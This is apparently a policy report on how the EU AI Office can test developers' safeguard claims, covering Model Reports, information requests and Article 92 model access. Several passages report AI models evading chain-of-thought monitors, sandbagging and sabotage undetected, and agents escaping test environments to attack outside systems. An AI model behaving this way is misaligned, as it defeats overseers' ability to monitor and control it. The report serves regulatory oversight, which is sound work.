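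A model that qualifies still needs a Model Report, in which the signatory must justify the comparison. But the signatory doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk, either before release or for monitoring afterwards. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Meanwhile, the model can stay on the market with less outside scrutiny than it should have had.

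The exemption mostly suits smaller or cheaper models. It is much harder to claim for a new flagship model, because a flagship is normally meant to beat its predecessor on benchmarks.

### What the public gets to see

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws that apply to the signatory require them. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what the signatory sends.

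The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and similarly safe models need no summary. It may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the safeguards' limitations, so an outsider may learn that a filter exists but not when it fails.

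### Two published documents

Companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Unlike a Model Report, a system card is written for the public, may leave things out and doesn't have to follow the Code's list. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, but what they tell the AI Office in confidence is unknown and could be much more detailed or candid. Their public documents still give some idea of how they argue, and can be compared with Measure 7.3(2), which requires a description of the safeguards, an argument that they are adequate and an account of their limitations.

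The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, touches on all three. Anthropic applies the same expanded biological safeguards as on its earlier models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as on Claude Opus 5. The summary mostly names these safeguards without describing them. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and runs verification programmes through which security professionals and biologists can get broader access.

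Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5's safeguards are adequate rests mostly on comparisons with earlier models. It calls the cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In biology, it found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from another earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It is reasonable to argue that safeguards that were good enough for an earlier model are good enough for one with similar abilities, but the reader still has to check whether they were good enough for the earlier model.

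The comparison is weaker for cyberattacks. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as Anthropic's strongest models yet in this field, and Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the Opus 5.5 card. Equally robust safeguards may not be enough for a stronger model. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because it says it has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks due to the model's capabilities. Opus 5.5's scores would also make it hard to claim that it is "similarly safe" to Mythos 5.1 for cyber offence, unless the increases were minor.

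Anthropic is fairly frank about limitations. It is still trying to reduce how many harmless requests its filters block. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on surveillance and influence operations. When run as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A version with reduced safety training was also better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, so an official would want to know how much of that ability remains once the safeguards are on.

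Some of the information Measure 7.4 requires is public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. In a Model Report, Anthropic would also have to attach any available reports from independent evaluators and explain its choice of evaluator.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with redactions, is a closer public equivalent of the Model Report. It breaks the argument about misaligned models into numbered claims and has a separate section on limitations. One claim is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That is more useful to an official than a general assurance of safety, because it shows which part of the argument the company considers weak.

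OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, describes the safeguards in more detail. OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks and to refuse more readily when a user looks high-risk, and it monitors for misbehaviour whenever customers let the model use tools. For security, it encrypts saved copies of the model and isolates internal work more strictly. A separate OpenAI account of its preparations describes its defence against cyber abuse as layers of refusals, automatic classifiers and later detection of misuse. This would be a reasonable start on the first part of Measure 7.3(2).

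The argument for adequacy is less convincing, because it consists largely of comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. These improvements may not be enough, because Astra is also the first model that OpenAI places at the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

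OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains some of the missing evidence. Resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Despite this big improvement, an attacker who made a thousand attempts of the same difficulty would still expect about two to succeed. OpenAI says it expected its earlier models to do badly on some of the jailbreak tests because the prompts were designed to defeat them. It also ran a harder test in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

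OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, such as classifiers, which it says make the model much harder to abuse. The results therefore probably understate the protection in practice, but the tests don't measure by how much. Under the Code, OpenAI would have to explain to the AI Office why its safeguards as a whole, not just the refusal training, are robust enough.

OpenAI also admits to more than minor limitations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse. More seriously, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. The company looks for signs of trouble in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Astra is better at controlling that text and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed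 Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Information about how well mitigations work belongs in a Model Report under Measure 7.5, which gives an example close to this situation, a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. This situation also belongs under limitations in Measure 7.3(2), because OpenAI counts monitoring as an extra layer of protection. It is relevant to the capability tests too, since a model that can hide deliberate underperformance may score below its actual capability.

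## How the AI Office asks for documents

An official who doubts a claim in a Model Report can start by asking the company about it. The AI Office can do this in an informal technical compliance dialogue or in a structured dialogue, which the AI Act allows before a formal request. The Commission can instead send a formal request for information under Article 91 of the Act, with a deadline and a warning about fines.

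### From dialogue to formal request

Technical compliance dialogues are the Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office began holding them in the year before its enforcement powers took effect, and planned to continue them after August 2026 and, if anything, hold more. It may use its formal powers where a dialogue is "not sufficient". The Commission doesn't define that phrase, so the Office can decide when to move from dialogue to formal powers.

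Companies seem to have liked this arrangement. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, December 2026).

An informal dialogue is quick, and engineers may speak more freely when their lawyers don't have to check every sentence. It can also cover models that the Act may not reach yet. In April 2026, Anthropic was discussing its cybersecurity models with the Commission before they were available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. But a company can leave awkward questions unanswered and keep its model on sale while the talks go on.

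The structured dialogue comes from Article 91(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024. The Office "may" open one before a formal request but doesn't have to, and a provider can't insist on it. The article sets no rules on the dialogue's length or scope. It is probably most useful for finding out which documents exist, because a request that names a particular test report is much harder to evade than one for "relevant information".

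### What a request must contain and what it can reach

A law firm's briefing on Mondaq, written after the first requests went out, sets out the formal requirements of Article 91. In each request, the Commission must:

- name the legal basis and the purpose;
- identify the information it wants;
- set a deadline for the answer;
- warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

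The stated purpose of a request limits what the Commission can ask for, so a provider could object to an unrelated question. Within that limit, the Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. "Additional information" is broad enough to cover questions that no existing document answers, so the provider may have to write something new.

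The most useful document for checking a safeguard claim is often the justification file under Measure 10.1. The Office can also ask for fuller descriptions of tests and safeguards, and for more test samples. Signatories have promised to provide all of this on request, so an ordinary letter may be enough. A formal request adds the threat of a fine, and the Office can also send one to a company that never signed the Code, such as Meta. Meta has no justification file in the Code's sense, but the Office can still ask why it considers its safeguards adequate.

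What the AI Office learns depends a lot on how it words its request. If the Office suspects that a company's biology filter is weak and asks the company to describe the filter, it will probably get a polished description. It would learn more by asking for the results of every attempt to get past the filter since March, including tests the company abandoned, and the date each result reached the people who approved the release.

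The Office needs some idea of what to look for before it can ask such questions. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. An employee who knows about an abandoned test could tell the Office to ask for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if at least a third of the panel's members agree, though the Office may refuse.

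The Office has less power to carry out inspections itself. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of a provider's premises under Article 75a, which was not in the 2024 text, but only for AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision. For models, it describes requests for information, followed by an evaluation under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. Many large developers make both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, so the Office might gain access to a developer's premises by investigating the chatbot. Lawyers would have to settle whether it could then use what it found against the model.

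### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests about three weeks after its powers began. One set, on safety and security, went to providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described it in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

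Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The Commission also enclosed guidance on how companies should arrange external evaluations, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. This could make the next round of answers easier to judge, since companies that received the guidance can hardly say they didn't know what the Office expected.

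The reported topics do not include how well refusals and filters withstand jailbreaks. The questions about external evaluators are the closest, because outside testers often try to get past safeguards, but those questions are more about how a company arranges its tests than what the tests found.

The second set of requests dealt with copyright and the training-data summaries that providers must publish. According to Euractiv, it went to developers who hadn't published the summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. This is the escalation the Commission had described, from informal questions to formal ones.

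The safety requests fit that pattern less well. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission didn't send them to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. But she confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received one, although a Commission spokesman had said that the Commission was in close contact with both. Close contact evidently doesn't exempt a company from a formal request.

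Sources disagree on when the first requests went out. Mätzler says Monday 24 August, and the law firm on Mondaq says Saturday 29 August. The later date can't be right for the first requests, because Euractiv published its interview on Wednesday 26 August and wrote that the Commission had used its powers that week. A Commission spokesman also confirmed the requests to Borak that day (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published that weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. So 24 August is the best date available, though it comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents providers.

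Sources disagree on how many companies received the questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone, while Borak and Boursorama give more than 30 as the total for copyright and safety. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies received safety questions and about 20 received copyright questions, which supports the combined total. Mätzler's account complicates this a little. He writes that providers of the most advanced models received "additional questions" under Article 55, which suggests they got the general ones too.

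Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by early November and that the Office was analysing their answers (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

### Whether a company must answer a "simple request"

According to Mätzler, the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is one that a company doesn't have to answer, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The company must answer if the Commission makes the request by formal decision. Orrick (2024), a law firm, looked to competition cases for lessons about the AI Act's investigative powers two years before anyone could use them.

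The briefing on Mondaq describes the same two kinds of request for AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75(1), such as a model developer's own chatbot. For models, it describes only one kind of request, under Article 91. According to the briefing, a provider who ignores an Article 91 request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The 2024 text of the Act supports this. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failure to comply. Neither article mentions simple requests or decisions. Mondaq's briefing, published after the amendments of July 2026, does not indicate that they changed this for models.

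Virkkunen said the requests would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe. In October, the German news agency dpa reported that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026)).

The Commission's choice of title remains odd. Euractiv also reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. This resembles the two steps in competition law. The most likely explanation is that a model provider has to answer the first request, but the Commission would send a second before fining anyone. A company that had ignored the first could still have argued that the title misled it. Every company replied, so no court has had to rule on that argument.

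### The summer incidents and the follow-up questions

The requests followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In mid-July, an agent (an AI program that acts on its own) running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. More than 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during tests.

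Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before telling the public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express. The August requests came less than four weeks later. The incidents probably prompted some of the safety questions, especially the one about environments that models can't break out of, but they don't explain the copyright questions.

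On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, so it sent its requests. Constantin notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this.

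The Office probably did not send a separate set of requests in October. In a speech in Dublin on the day of the Euronews report, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, which are the topics of the August requests. In Lisbon on 9 November, she mentioned the August requests and then new questions, specifically about the incidents, that the Commission had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Euronews may have known of an exchange that she left out. If not, the main news in October was that the Commission had named two of the companies it wrote to in August.

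The Commission's November questions were more pointed. According to DN, it asked how many incidents there had been, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices. Virkkunen said that the companies' incident reports didn't give the Commission a full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

"Investigation" is also a strong word for these requests for information, which Boursorama describes as a step before any formal investigation. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying in November that the first actions are always requests and that investigations are also possible. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

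### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority to ask about these incidents, because the AI Act covers models on the market and not those still being tested. They rely on Article 2(8) of the 2024 text, which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. An agent's hack of another company's servers does not meet that definition.

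In a reply quoted in Italian by Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation and says it could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and the companies.

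The official's position is sensible policy, because it would be strange if a company had to protect the public from a model it sells but not from one that escapes. It is weaker as a reading of the text, because Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, while the official's test depends on whether the model has affected the market. The article does make an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned tests outside a laboratory, and an escape is unplanned.

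Still, the lawyers' objection is weaker than it seems. Some of the Act's duties apply before a model is released, since providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The exemption would also be of little help if any of the models involved was already on the market at the time of the test.

The Commission's best answer is probably that it can ask about the test without regulating it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market and must keep the risks from those models acceptable. If an agent escaped a test environment because of weak isolation or poor monitoring, the company's released models may have the same weak protections. Such an incident can also be a reason to update a Model Report, so questions about it are relevant to compliance even if the test itself was exempt. This argument supports a request for documents,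 but it would be much harder to use to justify a fine for the escape.

The disagreement began before the incidents. In early July, Euronews (2026) reported that tech companies disputed whether the rules applied before a model's launch. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had so far preferred to have their models evaluated by the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power. Companies may be willing to show a model to outsiders before release but not want those outsiders to have the power to fine them.

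### What documents can settle about a safeguard

An official can find contradictions by comparing the Model Report with the justification file, the full test results, the company's public system card and its incident reports. For example, if the company claims in the Model Report that a filter covers every version of the model, but an internal description shows that business customers get a version without it, the official can establish that the claim is false without running a test.

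They can also show which tests are missing. Suppose a company releases a model's weights and relies on refusal training to keep the biological risk acceptable. If the company has no results from the fine-tuning tests that the Code requires, it hasn't supported its claim, even if the safeguard works.

Requests are perhaps most useful for finding bypasses the company already knew about. For example, its staff may have recorded a month before the release that the filter misses questions in Maltese. If the Model Report doesn't mention this, the Office has evidence that the account of limitations was incomplete when the company submitted it, even if the company later fixed the filter.

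A larger sample can reveal bad scoring. Suppose a company reports that its filter blocked 99% of several thousand attacks, and the Office wants to know how often the scorers marked a harmful answer as blocked. If the Model Report has only the minimum of five random samples and all five were scored correctly, the error rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five correct samples would occur about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). If 300 samples were all scored correctly, the upper limit would fall to about 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This works only if the sample is random, so the Office should ask for a numbered list of all the attacks and pick the 300 itself.

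Even perfect scoring doesn't show that the attacks were any good. A filter can block 99% of weak attacks and still fail against a skilled attacker. The full transcripts would help an expert judge how hard the testers tried, but they can't show whether other attacks would have worked. They also become outdated as attackers invent new methods after the company's tests.

The company also writes most of the documents and decides which ones answer the request. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but a company can't hand over information it doesn't have. As Virkkunen said in Lisbon, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A developer that never noticed an escape could answer every question about it honestly and still leave the Office misinformed.

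Documents can discredit a safeguard claim more easily than they can confirm one. If the file is consistent, the tests are complete and every known bypass has a fix, the Office can conclude that the company did its work properly, but someone has to attack the safeguard to find out whether it would stop a determined attacker today.

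## How the AI Office gets access to a model

To test a safeguard by attacking it, the AI Office needs access to the model, and often to a version that customers never see. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a model and lets the Commission demand access to it. The details are in an implementing regulation, a type of EU law in which the Commission sets out how to apply an existing act.

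### When the Office may evaluate a model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The Office doesn't need the Board's approval.

The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" mean that the Office can investigate without an alert. It also doesn't have to ask for documents before evaluating a model for systemic risks.

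If the Office doubts a safeguard, it could seek access on either ground, insufficient information or systemic risk. Article 92 doesn't define "insufficient", so a company that has answered every question might argue that the Office has all the information it needs. The Office could reply that documents alone can't show whether a filter works. It can avoid this dispute by using the systemic-risk ground if it can link the safeguard to large-scale harm. That link is easy to show for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, but much harder for one that stops a chatbot from insulting people.

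Before requesting access to a model, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, as it may before requesting information. The Office can use the dialogue to find out which versions of the model exist and which filters are used with them.

Like a request for information, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, but it must also give reasons. The provider or its representative must comply, and a company must act through people with the authority to represent it. Article 92 places no duty on a cloud company that hosts the model, or on a business that has built its own filter around the model.

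### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission consulted on the draft implementing regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final text on 20 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives 10 August as the date the regulation entered into force, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

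Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission requests access by a formal decision. The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, as well as the time limit. The access may include:

- application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends queries to the model;
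- internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is interacting with the model.

The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the list of access it can request is explicitly open-ended. This goes well beyond Article 92, which lists only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

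CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, called the draft's access rules "clearly disproportionate". It wanted the Commission to prefer APIs and to treat any access to a model as a last resort. AI & Partners, another business association, objected that employee-level access would mean something different at each company (PPC Land, 2026). The final text partly addresses these objections by requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A company could use this wording to resist a demand for its weights if the Office only wants to test jailbreaks. That seems fair, since every extra form of access is another way for a model to leak.

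The final text is also stricter with providers in one respect. The draft required them to give access in a timely and effective manner, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. They must now give access without undue delay and without technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the model's response time) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time).

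The Commission sets the provider's deadline in each case, and neither the Act nor the regulation fixes a number of days. A provider that wants longer must give its reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.

The regulation also doesn't set a minimum length for the evaluation itself. The Future of Life Institute asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend them, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission didn't add this, though it can presumably set the length as one of the conditions in its decision.

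### Keeping the test secret and the model safe

The Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could watch the Office's test and block the exact prompts that worked without fixing the underlying weakness.

The draft would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" such logging. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the power, but CCIA Europe argued that it conflicted with the Act's cybersecurity duty, because providers need logs to notice intruders. CCIA Europe proposed confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments instead. The Commission dropped "and remove" from the final text but kept the rest of the provision.

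CCIA Europe has a point, especially where evaluators can reach the weights, because a thief who took over an evaluator's account would be much harder to catch with the logs off. The limit to what is "necessary" allows for a compromise in which the company could record who connected and when, but not what they typed.

Turning logs off also disables safeguards that depend on them, a problem neither side raised in its response. For example, a company may review past conversations to find and ban people who misuse its model. If the Office wants to test such a safeguard, it would have to leave the logs on and accept that the company can see what it is doing.

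The regulation also includes protections for the company's secrets. Outside experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential and to maintaining security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them, whereas the draft only required it to take these into account. If the Office requests access to the weights, it could work with them on the company's own machines rather than receive a copy, which would avoid creating another target for thieves.

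### How the Commission appoints independent experts

The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It normally finds them through a public call for expressions of interest, and may keep a standing list to choose from without a new selection. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's financial rules.

CCIA Europe opposed appointing panel members, partly because the panel's tasks include warning the Office about risky models. Someone who helped to raise an alert might be less neutral when investigating it. But Article 92 allows experts from the panel, so the implementing regulation probably couldn't have excluded them altogether. The Commission could avoid most of the problem by not choosing anyone who supported the alert, although the regulation doesn't require this.

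To judge whether experts are independent, the Commission looks at whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It also considers their earlier appointments as evaluators and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, these are factors to weigh, so a past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

The regulation also requires experts to declare their interests. The Future of Life Institute had pointed out that the draft lacked this duty, even though the Commission's rules for the scientific panel included it. The Institute also asked for a 12-month ban on working for a provider after an appointment, so that experts would not write favourable reports in the hope of a job, but the regulation does not include one.

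Companies gained something as well. They may submit reasoned observations if they think an expert lacks the necessary independence or expertise, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point. This is a very high bar, but a lower one would let a company delay a test by objecting to one expert after another. (The clause on ending appointments refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, when they are actually in paragraph 5. This is probably just a drafting mistake.)

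### Whether this is enough to test a safeguard

The regulation lists forms of access, while testers classify access by model version and layer of protection. The text covers some of the access a safeguard test needs, but the Office would have to argue for the rest.

| What the tester needs | Most relevant wording | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Enough queries, at a usable speed | Performance, latency and throughput; no constraints that materially impede the evaluation | Explicit |
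| The weights, to see whether refusals survive further training | Access to model weights | Access is explicit, retraining is implied |
| The model's hidden reasoning | Inspecting the system state; employee-level access | Probably covered |
| The configuration that customers use | Access through APIs; conditions set in the decision | Probably covered |
| A helpful-only version | Components named in the decision; employee-level access | Arguable, and weaker if no such version exists |
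| Filters and monitors around the model | Source code; hosting infrastructure | Open to dispute |

Companies often limit how many queries a customer can send, and may suspend accounts that keep sending dangerous ones. Either measure would end a serious test attack on a filter within hours. The regulation gives the Office a good basis for demanding an exemption from both, but its evaluation chapter has no provision on who pays for the computing power.

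Companies may hide part or all of a model's chain of thought from customers. If a company's employees can read it, the Office can ask for the same access. The Future of Life Institute illustrates why this access matters with METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance, and the institute concludes that nobody could have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

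A helpful-only version has few or no safety mitigations, so testing it shows what the model can do without them. The institute asked the Commission to state explicitly that its powers cover versions from both before and after a company adds safeguards, but the Commission didn't. If employees already use a helpful-only version, employee-level access should include it. The Office could also argue that refusals are a technical constraint that impedes testing of the model's capabilities, although the company's lawyers would reply that refusals are part of the model and not a constraint on access to it.

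If no helpful-only version exists, the regulation doesn't clearly oblige the company to make one. The Office could use its access to the weights to train away the model's refusals, but this takes time and skill, and poor training could damage the abilities the Office wants to measure.

The hardest case is a safeguard outside the model, such as a separate program that checks every prompt and answer, or monitoring of customers' accounts for suspicious patterns. Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the implementing regulation refers to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model". A company could argue that its filter is part of the surrounding system, and that an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the Act does. CCIA Europe made the same argument about other parts of the draft.

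The Office has a better argument for examining the filter. Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate the model's risks, and the provider presents the filter as one of its mitigations. At least when the Office checks compliance, it can hardly judge whether the provider meets that duty without looking at the filter. The access it can request also includes source code and hosting infrastructure, where such filters usually run. A provider that relies on a filter to call its risks acceptable would also weaken its own case by refusing to let the Office examine it.

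Even if the company won this dispute, the Office could test the filter through the ordinary API. Queries sent that way pass through any filters the company has placed on the API, so the Office would see whether an attack succeeds. It might not learn which layer stopped a failed attack, or whether a slightly different prompt would have got through.

The Office can also get access through its powers over AI systems, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. It could use these powers to examine the filters in a developer's own chatbot, but usually not a filter that another business has added to its own product.

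### Access for external evaluators under the Code

The Code is more explicit than the regulation about access to a model's chain of thought and to versions with fewer safety mitigations. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model on the market. This access includes the chain of thought, where available, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

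Measure 3.5 also protects these evaluators from legal or technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account, for testing the model or publishing what they find. This protection matters because the company's terms of use often forbid the easiest way to get past a safeguard. In return, evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

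Appendix 3.5 calls for independent external evaluations in addition to the company's own tests for the Model Report, with the exceptions described earlier. Appendix 3.4 covers the testers' working conditions, including the benchmark of 20 business days.

All this can produce evidence about a safeguard without the AI Office using any of its powers. But the company chooses the evaluators, and much depends on what it considers "adequate". The Future of Life Institute cites research showing that companies typically give outside evaluators only API access, so they can't see the model's internals. In an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission chooses the testers and sets the terms of access.

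The Code can still strengthen the Office's position when it uses Article 92. A signatory that accepts the 20-day benchmark for other testers can't easily argue that the Office needs only a week, even though the benchmark doesn't bind the Office. Likewise, if outside evaluators have already used a helpful-only version, the company will struggle to claim that it is too dangerous to share with the regulator.

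The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on them in January 2027. The Office asks how long such access should last, who should settle disputes over its scope, and when a company may redact the results. These questions are still open for voluntary arrangements, but the Commission can already demand employee-level access under Article 92.

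### No announced evaluation by December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission was so far only requesting information about the summer's incidents. On 2 December, Mätzler also described requests for information.

The Commission could have begun an evaluation confidentially, because the regulation doesn't require it to announce evaluations or publish the results. But it was still sending OpenAI and Anthropic new questions in November, which suggests that it hadn't yet reached that stage, at least with the incidents.

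The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tested one of the most advanced models, but it got access by agreement with the developer, Anthropic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in late May. Months of negotiation followed over the type and scope of access, and White House restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

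These talks began before the Commission could use Article 92, which would have allowed it to set a deadline and threaten a fine. But a fine would be of limited use if US export rules prohibited the company from giving the access the Commission demanded. The implementing regulation has no provision for such a conflict, and an EU official admitted that the problem could arise again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

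## How a safeguard claim can be tested

Suppose the AI Office has the access it asked for and wants to check the claim "our biological-misuse filter is robust and state of the art". It can't test the claim as worded, because the company hasn't said what the filter should block, whom it should stop or which other filters it beats. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and their safeguards, recommends settling such questions before collecting evidence. The first of five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) is for the developer to write down what its safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers it has in mind.

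The claim then splits into three parts that the Office can test separately:

- the filter covers the relevant requests;
- it holds against a determined attacker;
- it does at least as well as the best alternatives.

A filter can pass one part and fail another. It might block every plainly worded request about dangerous pathogens, but a skilled attacker might still get past it in an afternoon.

### What evidence each part needs

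Appendix 3.3 of the Code has three questions for a company that tests its safeguards: how far they work as planned; how far people have got around them, switched them off or subverted them; and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The first question is mostly about coverage and the second about robustness, while the third applies to both. None of them covers how the safeguard compares with anyone else's, which matters when a company claims that its filter is state of the art, and so ahead of best practice.

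| Part of the claim | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The filter's decisions on many harmful and harmless requests | A topic, language or version in which harmful requests get through |
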